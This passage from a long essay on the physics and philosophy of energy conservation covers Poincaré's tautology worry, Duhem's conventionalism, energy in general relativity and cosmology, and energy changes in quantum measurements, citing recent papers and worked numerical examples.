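A box that weighs 25 ounces accounts for the three missing blocks. If it had weighed 24, its weight would have implied two and two-thirds blocks, which would have been evidence against the rule. The mother could have protected her rule from all evidence by saying that the missing blocks were in an invisible cupboard. Physicists are more tempted to do this with energy because there are no blocks, as the Lectures stress, and they have only the other terms in the formula.

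### Something is always constant

Poincaré also argued mathematically that if the world is deterministic, something must remain constant, so it is a tautology to say that something does. Suppose n numbers describe the state of a system, and the state at one moment determines how each number will change. The equations of motion then have n − 1 independent constants, which are functions of the state that keep the same value throughout any one history.

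Two cups of tea cooling in a room show how little such a constant can mean. Let x and y be the number of degrees by which each cup is warmer than the room, and suppose that the second cools twice as readily as the first:

dx/dt = −kx and dy/dt = −2ky, where k is a fixed rate.

Two numbers describe the state, so there should be one constant, and it is x²/y. If both cups start 60 degrees above room temperature, x²/y starts at 60. When the first has fallen to 30 degrees above, the second has fallen to 15, and 30²/15 is again 60. So x²/y stays constant even though both cups lose heat the whole time.

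Any function of x²/y is constant too, and *Machine Learning Conservation Laws of Dynamical systems* (2024) notes that a system with one such constant has infinitely many. It also states that a system with D variables has up to D − 1 independent constants, which is more careful than Poincaré's claim. In a chaotic system, the constants that exist over short stretches of a motion may not join up into well-behaved functions of the state. *History-Dependent Dynamical Invariants in the Lorenz System* (2025) nevertheless reports three constants for the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos, by using integrals over the system's past. But if such integrals are allowed, one can make any quantity constant by subtracting its change so far.

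Zimmer (2024), in *Constants of Motion for Conserved and Non-conserved Dynamics*, finds a constant for the damped oscillator, as Leone and Gourieux did, and interprets it as a sign that the oscillator and its surroundings together conserve energy. This seems wrong, because the oscillator's equation leaves out what happens to the energy it loses. The equation would have the same constant even if that energy were destroyed. *Constant of Motion for several one-dimensional systems* chooses among possible constants by requiring that they reduce to the usual energy when some interaction is negligible, which is sensible but relies on already knowing what energy is.

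### What gives the law content

Energy conservation is more than a tautology if energy is a fixed, additive function of independently measurable quantities, and if the same function works in every process. Physicists have to settle the formula for each form of energy before the experiment, and may not choose a value afterward just to keep the total constant. Additivity means the total energy of several bodies is the sum of their separate energies, plus terms for any forces between them.

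Additivity gives a reason to use energy and not its square. Suppose that two distant bodies have energies of 3 and 4 joules, and that the second then sends 2 joules to the first as light, which leaves them with 5 and 2. The energies add up to 7 before and after, but their squares add up to 25 before and 29 after. This test does not require anyone to separate T, U and Q, so it still works in the electrical case that troubled Poincaré. (It leaves a little freedom, since one could add in a multiple of another conserved total, such as electric charge.)

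The function must work in every process, which rules out x²/y. If someone puts a lid on one of the cups, x²/y starts to change, with no matching change elsewhere in the room. *Formulation of the laws of conservation and non-conservation* (2019) would count x²/y as a constant of motion but not as a conserved quantity. The tea's energy is conserved even though it isn't constant, because it changes only by the amount that passes to the room.

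Poincaré saw part of this answer. His argument assumed that the present state of the world fixes its future. If it doesn't, he wrote, the law has a meaning after all, as "a limitation imposed on freedom". Similarly, when people can disturb a system as they like, energy conservation limits what they can achieve by doing so. Poincaré also held that the law affirms a real relation between the different things we call energy, and might therefore be false. He thought physicists would know they had extended it too far when it stopped helping them predict new phenomena.

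### Heat, fields, rest mass and the neutrino

People could already measure heat without referring to work, by mixing hot and cold water and reading a thermometer, so heat was not just a name for missing mechanical energy. In the 1840s James Joule warmed water by stirring it with paddles driven by falling weights, and he also produced heat with electric currents and by compressing air. All these methods gave roughly the same ratio of energy to heat, which on modern figures is 4.19 joules to warm a gram of water by one degree Celsius. One experiment is enough to set the ratio, and the others then have to agree with it. If stirring had given 4 joules and electricity 6, no single formula for heat would have conserved energy in both cases.

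Field energy accounts for the energy of light in transit. When a star gives off light, nothing else gains the energy it has lost for years. Poincaré mentions the idea that the light "must be somewhere" in the meantime, which was one reason physicists believed in an ether. Assigning energy to empty space would be suspicious if it only filled this gap, but the energy of a field can also be calculated from a separate measurement. One can measure the strength E of an electric field by the force on a small charge, and the energy per unit volume is then ½ε₀E². For a field of a million volts per metre, that is about 4.4 joules per cubic metre. If the field lies between two charged plates, joining them with a wire releases this amount for each cubic metre of field, almost all as heat.

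Einstein's formula E = mc² added rest mass to the energy total. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton fired protons at lithium and split its nuclei into pairs of helium nuclei. On modern figures, a lithium-7 atom and a hydrogen atom together have a mass of 8.0238 atomic units, and two helium atoms have 8.0052. The difference of 0.0186 units corresponds to 17.3 MeV. Physicists find the masses by bending the paths of ions in electric and magnetic fields, and can find the energy of the helium nuclei from how far they travel through air. The helium nuclei carry off about 17 MeV more than the proton brought in, as the formula predicts.

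The neutrino was the weakest of these entries for a long time, since its main job was to carry energy that had gone missing. Its detection in 1956 showed that the particle exists, but not that it carries the right amount. Beryllium-7 provides a better check. Its nucleus can absorb one of the atom's own electrons, and it then usually emits only a neutrino. The masses imply that the neutrino takes 0.862 MeV. A particle with this energy and almost no mass has a definite momentum, so the nucleus, of mass M, should recoil with a kinetic energy of

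E²/2Mc² = 0.862²/(2 × 6,535) MeV, or about 57 electronvolts,

where E is now the neutrino's energy. Raymond Davis measured the recoil in 1952 and found about 56. The missing energy and the missing momentum therefore fit a single light particle, although nothing in the bookkeeping for energy alone required them to.

### What a refutation would look like

The clearest refutation would be a repeatable closed cycle with a net gain of energy. For example, a machine might repeatedly lift a weight and return to exactly its starting state while instruments at its boundary detect no energy coming in. An undiscovered form of energy inside the machine would not explain the gain if its amount depended only on the machine's state, because it would return to its starting value after every cycle. A defender of the law would have to claim that the machine had not returned to its starting state or that something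 had entered unnoticed. Researchers could investigate both claims, for example by running the machine until a hidden store should have run down, or by moving it and changing its shielding.

The failure of every attempt to build a perpetual motion machine is weaker evidence for energy conservation than it may seem. Poincaré points out that the impossibility of perpetual motion implies energy conservation only for reversible processes. If friction destroyed a little energy, nobody could run the process backwards to gain energy. An experimenter could discover such a loss only by measuring it directly.

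A repeatable energy deficit would count against the law if no undetected particles could account for it. Physicists can't search for every conceivable particle, but relativity requires the total energy of any group of ordinary particles to be at least c times their total momentum. If a certain decay were always missing 1 MeV of energy and 3 MeV/c of momentum, no ordinary particle or group of them could have carried both away.

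### How far the conventionalist can go

Conventionalists hold that some scientific principles are choices that no experiment can overturn. Stump (2024), in *French Conventionalism*, stresses that Poincaré applied this view only to the geometry of space and a few principles of physics, and thought that experience guides even those choices. The best conventionalist reply to the tests above comes from the physicist Pierre Duhem, a contemporary of Poincaré.

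Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, argues that an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone. Someone who measures heat relies on a theory of thermometers and on the insulation of the apparatus. The argument about missing momentum relies on relativity and on the conservation of momentum. If a prediction fails, the physicist can deduce that at least one assumption is false, but not which one.

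This seems right, and it means that no single observation can force anyone to give up energy conservation. But the same is true of every hypothesis in physics, so it doesn't make energy conservation a definition. Duhem used this point against Poincaré's claim that experiment could never overthrow the principles of mechanics. He writes that for thousands of years nothing seemed more certain than that light travels in straight lines through a uniform medium. Carpenters relied on this principle to check whether a piece of wood was straight, and it had practically become the definition of a straight line. Physicists attributed the diffraction effects that Grimaldi had observed to some source of error, until they tired of doing so, gave up the principle and rebuilt optics.

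Duhem thinks that "good sense" tells physicists when to stop repairing a theory. Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the theory that light consists of particles with one correction after another, but he gave up after Léon Foucault's experiment showed that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Logic would have allowed another correction. Good sense is vague, as Duhem admits, and people can disagree about it for a long time. The standard can be more definite for energy, where a new form is a reasonable repair if it has its own formula and predicts something besides the missing amount. If physicists needed another new form for each experiment, they could still say that energy is conserved, but they could no longer predict anything from it.

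### A bound needs a fixed inventory

A principle that people protect by redefinition cannot limit a machine. Take the sealed box with 50 kilojoules of releasable energy, and suppose that it does 80 kilojoules of work. A defender of the law can say that the box must have held another 30 in some form that nobody had listed. The law survives, but the safety guarantee has failed. A usable bound has to be

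work done ≤ energy in the listed stores + energy that enters,

with a list that nobody may extend afterwards. The Feynman Lectures give one: gravitational, kinetic, heat, elastic, electrical, chemical, radiant, nuclear and mass energy.

Such a list can be wrong even if energy conservation is true. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium keeps giving off heat, at about a tenth of a watt per gram, with no visible change. In a year, it releases hundreds of times the energy of the same weight of TNT. If an engineer in 1902 had added up the familiar forms of energy in a sealed box of radium salt to limit how much it could release, that limit would have been far too low. Physicists now have good reasons to think that everyday machines contain no more surprises of this kind, but those reasons come from what they know about matter and its forces, not from energy conservation.

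Counting the box's entire rest mass would make the inventory much less likely to miss stored energy, because stored energy of any form adds to the mass of a box at rest. But a one-kilogram box then holds 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, almost two trillion times the 50 kilojoules in the example. To get a useful limit, the engineer has to assume that nothing in the box can release most of that energy, an assumption that depends on what the box contains and which reactions can happen there.

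## Is energy conserved in general relativity and an expanding universe?

Energy does not add up to a constant total in today's standard cosmology, even though critics of the steady-state theory objected to its creation of matter. Standard cosmology is based on general relativity, in which gravity is the curvature of spacetime. General relativity has an exact local law for energy and momentum, but in most spacetimes that law does not yield a constant total.

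### The local law

Physicists describe the energy of matter by the stress-energy tensor, T^μν, a table of numbers at each point that gives the density of energy and momentum, their rates of flow, and the pressure. (Matter here includes light and every other field except gravity.) In general relativity it obeys

∇_μT^μν = 0,

where ∇_μ is a rate of change that allows for curvature. Physicists call this covariant conservation. In flat spacetime it amounts to four balance equations, one for energy and three for momentum.

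The local conservation law, ∇_μT^μν = 0, follows from Einstein's field equation much as charge conservation follows from Maxwell's equations. The field equation sets T^μν proportional to the Einstein tensor, G^μν, which describes part of the curvature. In any curved spacetime, ∇_μG^μν is zero, so ∇_μT^μν must be zero too. If energy appeared in a box from nowhere, no geometry could satisfy the field equation there.

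J. Brian Pitts applies this to a debate about the soul in *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019). Some philosophers had argued that a soul could push on the brain without breaking any law, because energy is not conserved in general relativity. Pitts replies that the theory makes such a push harder to accommodate, since simply adding one to the equations tends to make them inconsistent.

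Writing out the allowance for curvature shows what has changed:

∂_μ(√−g T^μ_ν) = ½√−g T^αβ ∂_νg_αβ.

Here g_αβ is the metric, which determines distances and durations, and √−g converts a coordinate volume into a physical one. The left side contains the change in the amount inside a region and the flow across its boundary. In a balance equation, the right side would be zero. For energy, ν is time, so the right side is zero if the metric does not change with time, but not in general.

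### Why the local law gives no total

Electric charge is a plain number, so charges in different places can be added together, and the total stays constant in any spacetime provided that none escapes at the edges. Energy is harder to total because it is one component of a vector in spacetime, and its value depends on which direction counts as time. In flat spacetime, we can choose parallel time directions everywhere, but in curved spacetime, the result of carrying a direction from one place to another can depend on the route. There is therefore usually no agreed way to add up energies from distant places.

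A symmetry can supply the missing directions. Suppose that there is a direction K^ν at each point such that shifting everything along it leaves all distances and durations unchanged. K is then a Killing field, after the mathematician Wilhelm Killing, and it is timelike if the shift is a shift in time. It satisfies

∇_μK_ν + ∇_νK_μ = 0.

De Haro shows in *Noether's Theorems and Energy in General Relativity* how this gives a conserved energy. Multiply the stress-energy tensor by K and use the product rule:

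∇_μ(T^μνK_ν) = (∇_μT^μν)K_ν + T^μν∇_μK_ν.

The local law makes the first term on the right zero. The second term is zero because T^μν stays the same when its indices are swapped, whereas ∇_μK_ν changes sign. T^μνK_ν therefore has zero divergence, and because it has only one free index, like an electric current, it obeys an ordinary balance equation. The condition on K_ν is the time symmetry that Noether's theorem requires, expressed as a property of spacetime.

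Flat spacetime has infinitely many timelike Killing fields, one for each unaccelerated observer. As Maudlin and colleagues point out, the actual universe has none that covers all of it. Distances in an expanding universe change over time, so no shift in time leaves them unchanged. (A universe that contained only constant dark energy would be a partial exception, since it would have a time symmetry within a limited region around each observer.) General relativity therefore does not define a total energy for the universe, so it is slightly misleading to say that this total changes.

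### Radiation loses energy and dark energy gains it

One can still ask how much energy a growing region contains, as measured by observers who move with the expansion. Let a be the size of the universe relative to today, ρ the energy density and p the pressure. The local law becomes

d(ρa³) = −p d(a³),

where ρa³ is proportional to the energy in the region. Slow-moving matter has almost no pressure, so its energy stays the same. Radiation has p = ρ/3, which makes its energy fall as 1/a. Dark energy is whatever makes the expansion speed up. If its density is constant, then p = −ρ, and the energy in the region grows as a³.

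The microwave background that Penzias and Wilson found dates from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, when the universe had cooled to about 3,000 degrees. The radiation is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and distances have grown by a factor of about 1,100. A region that expands with the universe still contains about the same number of photons, but each has a wavelength about 1,100 times longer and therefore about 1/1,100 of the energy.

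A cube of intergalactic space that has grown with the universe and is now one kilometre across was about 91 centimetres across when the radiation was emitted. If we assume average densities and count rest mass as energy, its contents were roughly as follows.

| | Then | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Background radiation | 0.046 joules | 0.00004 joules |
| Ordinary and dark matter | 0.24 joules | 0.24 joules |
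| Dark energy, if its density is constant | 0.0000000004 joules | 0.53 joules |

The energy lost by radiation does not match the energy gained by dark energy, and most of the loss happened long before there was much dark energy. Dark energy grows according to the same equation as matter creation in the steady-state theory, though here the creation term follows from the local conservation law.

The formula for the growing cube also describes a gas that pushes out a piston, but the piston gains the energy that the gas loses. The universe has no such piston. The pressure is the same on both sides of the cube's imaginary walls, and the neighbouring cubes lose energy too. We can also explain the redshift of a single photon without supposing that something takes energy from it. The photon passes a series of observers, each moving away from the last, who measure lower and lower energies. This explanation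 still does not provide a total energy that is constant for all the observers.

### Is dark energy constant?

Cosmologists describe dark energy by the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, w = p/ρ, which is −1 if the density is constant. For any constant w, the dark energy in a region that expands with the universe is proportional to a^(−3w), where a is the scale factor. Doubling every distance would multiply that energy by 8 if w is −1, and by about 5.3 if w is −0.8. The energy would stay the same only if w were 0, but dark energy with w = 0 would not speed up the expansion. So even if the density of dark energy changes over time, that does not restore energy conservation.

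The main evidence comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie a certain distance apart, and how large that distance appears at different epochs shows how fast the universe was expanding. Researchers usually fit w = w₀ + w_a(1 − a), where w₀ is today's value and w_a measures how much w has changed. If dark energy's density is constant, w₀ = −1 and w_a = 0.

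DESI's second data release covers more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. *Present Day Cosmic Acceleration from SDSS and DESI BAO* (2026) reports that, when combined with the microwave background and one of three sets of exploding stars, the data disfavour a cosmological constant at 2.8, 3.8 or 4.2σ, depending on the set. The team behind the 4.2σ set later recalibrated its data, and the figure fell to 3.2σ. A 3.2σ result would arise by chance about once in 700 tries, and particle physicists usually wait for 5σ before they claim a discovery. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried five formulas for w in *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO* and got between 2.1 and 3.7σ. *A Unified Tracer Analysis of DESI DR2 Baryon Acoustic Oscillations* (2026) finds 3.2 to 3.4σ, so regrouping DESI's galaxies makes little difference.

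The preference for changing dark energy depends on combining different kinds of data, so a small error in matching the data sets could look like a change. With DESI's measurements and only minimal outside assumptions, *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) finds w₀ = −0.64 ± 0.26 and w_a = −1.04 ± 0.82, which is no significant evidence of change. But Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reports that a new catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding stars also suggests that dark energy is changing. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as saying she is "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. Whether dark energy is changing seems to be an open question.

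### Systems that do have a total

A star in an otherwise empty universe has a definite total energy. Spacetime becomes flat far from the star (it is "asymptotically flat"), and the time symmetry there is enough to define a total even if the star explodes. Physicists can find this total from outside. Similarly, in Newtonian gravity, adding up the inward gravitational acceleration over the surface of a large sphere gives 4πGM, where M is the mass inside and G is Newton's constant.

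General relativity defines the total energy of an isolated system in two ways. The ADM mass, named after Richard Arnowitt, Stanley Deser and Charles Misner, is calculated on surfaces infinitely far away at one moment. Radiation never gets that far in a finite time, so the ADM mass includes it and stays constant. The Bondi mass, named after Hermann Bondi, is calculated on surfaces that move outward at the speed of light. It excludes radiation that has already passed them, so it falls as gravitational waves leave the system. In September 2015, detectors recorded the merger of two black holes of about 36 and 29 solar masses, which left one of about 62. Treated as an isolated system, the pair had an ADM mass of about 65 solar masses throughout, while its Bondi mass fell by about three.

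A pulsar that Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered in 1974 provided an earlier check. It is a neutron star that emits very regular radio pulses and orbits another neutron star every 7.75 hours. General relativity predicts that the pair gives off gravitational waves with about 2 per cent of the power of the Sun's light. If that energy comes from the orbit, the stars must draw closer and the orbital period must shrink by about 76 microseconds a year. After a correction for the pair's acceleration within the Galaxy, the measured rate agrees with the prediction to within about 0.2 per cent.

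The agreement strongly supports general relativity. It is weaker evidence that gravitational waves carry energy, because one can also calculate the shrinking orbit from the field equation without mentioning energy, by working out how each star's delayed gravity acts on both stars.

### Does gravity have energy of its own?

Einstein wanted a balance equation that held everywhere, so he treated the extra term in the local law as energy and momentum that matter exchanges with the gravitational field. He defined a quantity t^μ_ν for the field such that

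∂_μ(√−g T^μ_ν + t^μ_ν) = 0.

This t^μ_ν is a pseudotensor, so its values do not translate properly from one set of coordinates to another. At any point, some choice of coordinates makes it zero. In 1918 Hans Bauer showed that describing empty, flat space in polar coordinates gives it gravitational energy. There are also infinitely many versions of t^μ_ν, because one can add any term that is automatically conserved on its own. Misner, Thorne and Wheeler conclude in their well-known textbook that anyone looking for a formula for local gravitational energy is looking for "the right answer to the wrong question".

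The philosopher Carl Hoefer, who defended fundamental laws against Cartwright, thinks we should give up energy conservation in general relativity. He argues that if the amount of gravitational energy at a point depends on the coordinates, there is no fact about how much is there. The total energies defined for isolated systems don't solve the problem, since they assume a spacetime that becomes flat far away, and ours does not.

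James Read replies that gravitational energy exists wherever something plays the role of energy. If spacetime has a timelike Killing field, the pseudotensor plays that role. According to De Haro, Read argues that such a field is a property of some spacetimes, not an extra structure that physicists impose. In other spacetimes, Read accepts an energy that depends on the frame of reference, as velocity does. He also thinks that treating a nearly isolated system as isolated is as legitimate as any other approximation in physics. He objects that Hoefer's view implies that gravitational waves carry no energy.

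One standard argument that gravitational waves carry energy involves two beads that can slide along a rough rod. A passing wave moves the beads back and forth, and friction warms the rod, so the wave must have brought the energy. Patrick Duerr examines this and three other standard arguments in a paper whose abstract appears on PhilArchive, and finds them all questionable. Inferring that the heat came from the wave seems to assume that energy is conserved, which Hoefer denies.

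Duerr also thinks that comparing gravitational energy with velocity understates the problem. Relabelling the points of space can change how much gravitational energy appears to flow, although nothing physical has changed. De Haro adds that when two observers disagree about a body's kinetic energy, a formula converts one value into the other, but no such general formula exists for the pseudotensor. Read's best case is also of limited use, because a spacetime with an exact timelike Killing field can't contain two stars spiralling together.

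In *Gauge-Invariant Localization of Infinitely Many Gravitational Energies from All Possible Auxiliary Structures* (2009), Pitts rejects the demand for one correct value of gravitational energy and treats the values in all possible coordinate systems as the components of a single object. On this view there are infinitely many gravitational energies, each with its own conservation law, so we shouldn't be surprised that they differ. Unaccelerated observers in flat spacetime already assign infinitely many energies to the same system, as in the example of the colliding asteroids, and nobody concludes that energy is unreal. The philosopher Vincent Lam objects that we still can't say how much energy a given region contains.

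Curiel (2018), in *On Geometric Objects, the Non-Existence of a Gravitational Stress-Energy Tensor*, proves that no tensor could do better under certain natural conditions. Ferreiro and Cavallaro (2026), in *When quantum field theory kicks in*, restate the conditions. A stress-energy tensor for gravity would have to

- depend on the curvature in the same way in every spacetime
- have two indices and stay the same if they are swapped
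- have the physical dimensions of stress-energy
- obey the local law by itself where there is no matter
- be non-zero wherever spacetime is curved.

Let R_μν be the Ricci tensor and R the Ricci scalar, both averages of the full curvature. The first three conditions leave only combinations of the form aR_μν + bRg_μν, where a and b are now constants. The local law then leaves only multiples of the Einstein tensor. But the field equation makes the Einstein tensor zero wherever there is no matter, even where a gravitational wave curves spacetime. So nothing satisfies all five conditions. Curiel concludes that any gravitational energy must be nonlocal, with no definite amount at any given point.

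Tullio Levi-Civita proposed in 1917 that the Einstein tensor, with a minus sign, be used to represent the energy of gravity. The energy of matter and gravity then adds up to zero everywhere. Einstein objected that such a law would allow a body to vanish without trace, since the total would be zero before and after. Levi-Civita's law has the fault that Poincaré saw in a law that amounts only to "something stays constant."

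Defenders of local gravitational energy have to reject one of Curiel's conditions. Jacobs and Read, in *Absolute representations and modern physics*, propose the Sparling form, which represents gravitational energy without depending on coordinates but is not a tensor on spacetime. Ferreiro and Cavallaro argue that Curiel's proof doesn't apply when matter obeys quantum theory, because making the matter's stress-energy finite adds a term that depends only on the metric. In most spacetimes, though, nobody can separate that term's energy from the energy of matter. De Haro prefers a quasi-local approach, which assigns energy to the surface around a region.

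Hoefer and Duerr seem to be right that there is no single, objective density of gravitational energy. But that is no reason to reject the total energy of a nearly isolated system, such as Hulse and Taylor's pair of stars. The dispute doesn't affect what a detector would record, since both sides accept the field equation.

### How large is the effect in a laboratory?

Maudlin and colleagues note that spacetime has no exact time symmetry anywhere but has many approximate ones, and that it is very nearly flat in a laboratory. The error in treating energy as conserved there is roughly the energy involved multiplied by the fractional change in the metric during the experiment.

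Take the box with 50 kilojoules of releasable energy, and suppose that all of it is light. The universe expands by about 7 parts in 100 billion a year. If the box grew at that rate, the light would lose about four microjoules a year. A real box does not grow, because the forces between its atoms hold it together. The expansion then matters only through the slight curvature it adds, which for a box of length L is roughly

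(HL/c)²,

where c is the speed of light and H, the rate of expansion, is about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ per second. For a one-metre box this is about 6 × 10⁻⁵³, far too small for any instrument to detect.

The Moon has a much larger effect. Its pull makes a one-kilogram weight slightly lighter when the Moon is overhead than when it is on the horizon. A machine inside the box could lift the weight by one metre when the Moon is overhead, lower it when the Moon is on the horizon, and gain about 1.6 microjoules, although nothing except gravity has passed through the walls. At two cycles a day, it would take more than 800 years to gain one joule. In Newtonian physics, this energy comes from the motion of the Moon and the Earth. In general relativity, the term on the right of the local law accounts for it, because the Moon's motion makes the metric inside the box change with time.

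The claim that total energy never changes therefore doesn't hold everywhere. Maudlin and colleagues compare it to Euclidean geometry, which people considered certain for centuries and still use to build houses. The claim differs from a hedged law like "birds can fly" because it depends on an exact condition, a time symmetry, and general relativity gives the size of the error where that condition fails. An engineer can add that error to the energy limit for the box. The corrected limit still depends on general relativity being accurate at that scale and on no large, unnoticed mass moving nearby, because walls don't block gravity.

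## Is energy conserved in a single quantum measurement?

Quantum theory raises a doubt about energy conservation that would remain even in perfectly flat spacetime. It concerns measurements on systems that have no definite energy beforehand. Such a system is in a superposition,

ψ = c₁|E₁⟩ + c₂|E₂⟩ + …,

where |E₁⟩ is a state with the definite energy E₁, and |c₁|² is the probability that a measurement will find E₁. The Schrödinger equation describes how ψ changes, using an operator for the total energy called the Hamiltonian. If the Hamiltonian doesn't change with time, the equation multiplies each c by exp(−iEt/ħ), which alters its phase but not its size. The probability of each energy therefore stays the same. Nobody disputes this, and it limits single runs as well as averages. If an isolated system starts with no chance of having more than 50 kilojoules, it has none later, as long as it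 obeys the Schrödinger equation.

An atom in an equal superposition of states with energies of 1 and 3 electronvolts has an average energy of 2 electronvolts. Measuring its energy gives either 1 or 3. Over many such atoms the results average 2, but in each run the atom's average energy changes by 1 electronvolt.

This doesn't revive the theory of 1924, in which energy balanced only over many collisions. Two particles can share a definite total in the state

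(|E₁⟩|E₂⟩ + |E₂⟩|E₁⟩)/√2.

Whenever one system is found to have energy E₁, the other has E₂, so their total energy is the same in every run. The puzzle arises when the total is indefinite.

### Can the apparatus make up the difference?

One reply is that the atom had no definite energy before the measurement, so it could not gain or lose any. Maudlin and colleagues answer this with an example that uses two measurements. An atom starts with an energy of exactly 1 electronvolt. The first measurement is of another quantity, chosen so that the atom ends up in the equal superposition. The second is of its energy. Half the time the result is 3 electronvolts, so the atom has gone from one definite energy to another.

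Maudlin and colleagues object to the natural explanation, that the instruments supplied the energy. They argue that if the atom, the instruments and their surroundings had an exactly definite total energy, their joint state could not change, so no measurement would take place. If the total is not definite, there is no single number to conserve. They also consider a total with a small spread, which would stay within that spread under the Schrödinger equation but might leave it in a collapse, the sudden jump to one result. They doubt that anyone could perform a measurement that did this.

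In 2021 Sean Carroll and Jackie Lodman argued that the jump in energy can be arbitrarily large, whatever the measuring process, and proposed an experiment to show it. They would trap one particle in a magnetic field, in a superposition of spin up and spin down. For an electron in a field of 10 tesla, these states differ in energy by about a thousandth of an electronvolt, and a stronger field makes the gap larger. A second particle flies past outside the field, and the magnetic force between the two links their spins. Measuring the second particle's spin far away then leaves the trapped one with a definite energy, although no instrument has interacted with it directly. Carroll and Lodman argue that the passing particle's change in energy is negligible.

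In a 2022 comment, Summhammer objects that "Energy Non-Conservation in Quantum Mechanics" neglects the trapped particle's effect on the passing one. He cites a similar problem, solved by P. L. Nash, in which a free particle hits one held by a spring. In every possible outcome, the free particle gains whatever energy the spring gives up. The same should hold for the spins, so a passing particle that flips the trapped one's spin must supply the energy from its own motion.

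This seems right about flips, but it doesn't answer Carroll and Lodman. The trapped particle was already in a superposition of up and down, and the passing particle can reveal whether it is up or down without flipping it. Each part of the superposition then keeps its energy throughout, but the measurement still selects one part, whose energy differs from the initial average.

### A photon that leaves with too much energy

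In the examples so far, the measured energy was at least one of those in the superposition. Aharonov, Popescu and Rohrlich (2016), in *On conservation laws in quantum mechanics*, which a journal published in 2021, describe a case where it isn't. They use the function

f(x) = [½(1 + α)exp(ix/N) + ½(1 − α)exp(−ix/N)]^N,

where N is a large whole number and α is greater than 1. Multiplying out the brackets gives a sum of waves exp(ikx) with k between −1 and 1. But for x much smaller than √N, each exponential is roughly 1 ± ix/N, so f is roughly (1 + iαx/N)^N, or exp(iαx). In the middle, f oscillates faster than any of the waves that make it up, which physicists call superoscillation.

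A photon is in a box, in a state built from f. Its energy is certainly no more than 1 unit, yet near the centre its wave looks like that of a photon with energy α. A device briefly opens the box there and inserts a mirror. If the photon comes out, its energy is close to α. In the paper's thought experiment, a photon of about 1 electronvolt emerges with a billion electronvolts.

The opener can't have supplied this energy. If the box had held a genuine high-energy photon, the mirror would have reflected it without giving it any energy. That photon and the actual one differ only far from the centre, and no signal from there can reach the opener while the box is open. The opener must therefore behave the same way in both cases.

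Energy is still conserved statistically, because the photon usually stays inside and is left with slightly less energy on average. Aharonov and colleagues reject this as an explanation, since it would mean that energy lost by photons in some boxes makes up for energy gained by photons that escape from others. For N = 100 and α = 2, the photon is near enough to the centre to escape at most about once in 10⁶⁰ tries. The example also doesn't break the limit on an isolated system's total energy, because an opener that acts within a fixed time must have a wide spread of energies.

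### The preparer's share

The same three physicists offer a solution in *Conservation laws and the foundations of quantum mechanics* (2023). The system that put the photon into its special state, the preparer, also exchanges energy with it. They work this out for angular momentum, using a particle on a ring. Just after the preparation, the particle has at most N units of angular momentum. In the rare runs where it is later found in the superoscillating region, it has about aN units, where a is greater than 1. In those runs, the preparer's distribution of angular momentum has shifted down by aN. The preparer lost more than the particle had received at that stage, and the particle later gained more than the measuring device gave it, but the two discrepancies cancel.

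Collins and Popescu (2024), in *Conservation Laws For Every Quantum Measurement Outcome*, extend the idea to ordinary superpositions. Suppose that a particle on a ring starts with no angular momentum, and a preparer puts it into an equal superposition of −1 and 1. If the preparer starts in the state Φ, the result is

(|Φ + 1⟩|−1⟩ + |Φ − 1⟩|1⟩)/√2,

where Φ + 1 is the same state with its angular momentum raised by one unit. If a measurement gives 1 for the particle, the preparer is one unit down. The measuring device only moves a pointer and contributes nothing.

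Collins and Popescu show that in their model, measuring the particle doesn't change the angular momentum distribution of whatever prepared the preparer, or of anything earlier in that chain, so the law can be tested without measuring the whole universe. They also argue that a superposition must have a preparer, because the phase between its parts corresponds to an angle on the ring, and an angle has meaning only relative to some other object. Both they and Aharonov and colleagues expect a similar result for energy but have not proved it in general.

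The account is persuasive about averages, but "conservation in every individual outcome" seems too strong. To create a nearly pure superposition, the preparer must have such a wide spread of angular momentum that losing one unit hardly alters its state. If the spread is 1,000 units, it would take about a million runs with the same outcome to reduce the statistical error to one unit. If the spread were narrow enough for the loss to be detectable in a single run, the preparer would carry a record of which value the particle had, which would destroy the superposition. Measuring the preparer's angular momentum would also make it jump, and balancing that change requires including whatever system prepared the preparer.

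### What each interpretation does with the energy

Interpretations of quantum theory differ on what happens in a measurement. Niels Bohr thought that quantum theory could not describe the apparatus itself. Maudlin and colleagues point out that anyone who agrees with him can assume that the apparatus offsets any change in the measured system's energy, but can't prove it.

In Hugh Everett's many-worlds view, collapse never happens and every result occurs in some branch of the universe. The average energy of all the branches together stays constant, so new branches require no extra energy, as Carroll stresses in a blog post, *Energy Conservation and Non-Conservation in Quantum Mechanics*. But an observer lives in one branch, and the average energy in that branch can change abruptly. *There is No Violation of Conservation Laws in Quantum Measurement* locates the missing quantity in "cross-terms",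 parts of the total that belong to pairs of branches rather than to either branch alone. These terms follow from a formula fixed in advance, so they aren't invented to save the conservation law. However, an observer in one branch has no practical way to detect them.

In pilot-wave theory, particles always have definite positions and a wave guides them. A particle with a definite energy in a closed box is at rest, however high that energy is, and starts to move only when someone opens the box. Adding a term Q, calculated from the wave, to the particle's kinetic and potential energy gives a total that changes whenever Q changes with time, even if no force acts. The theory makes the same predictions as standard quantum mechanics, so measured averages still balance when the preparer's share is included, but it doesn't give the particle a conserved energy of its own.

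Maudlin and colleagues conclude that none of these approaches provides a useful energy that is conserved in general. Later work on preparers weakens this conclusion for measured averages. The conclusion is strongest for theories in which collapse is a real physical process.

### Collapse theories predict heating

The simplest of these theories is GRW, named after Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber. Every particle has a tiny chance of suddenly localising, about 10⁻¹⁶ per second, or once in 300 million years. A large object contains so many particles that a superposition of it in two places collapses almost at once. Squeezing a particle's wave into a smaller space increases its average energy, by

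αħ²/4m

for each direction of motion, where m is the particle's mass and 1/√α is the width of the squeezed wave, about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. A proton gains about 3 billionths of an electronvolt in all.

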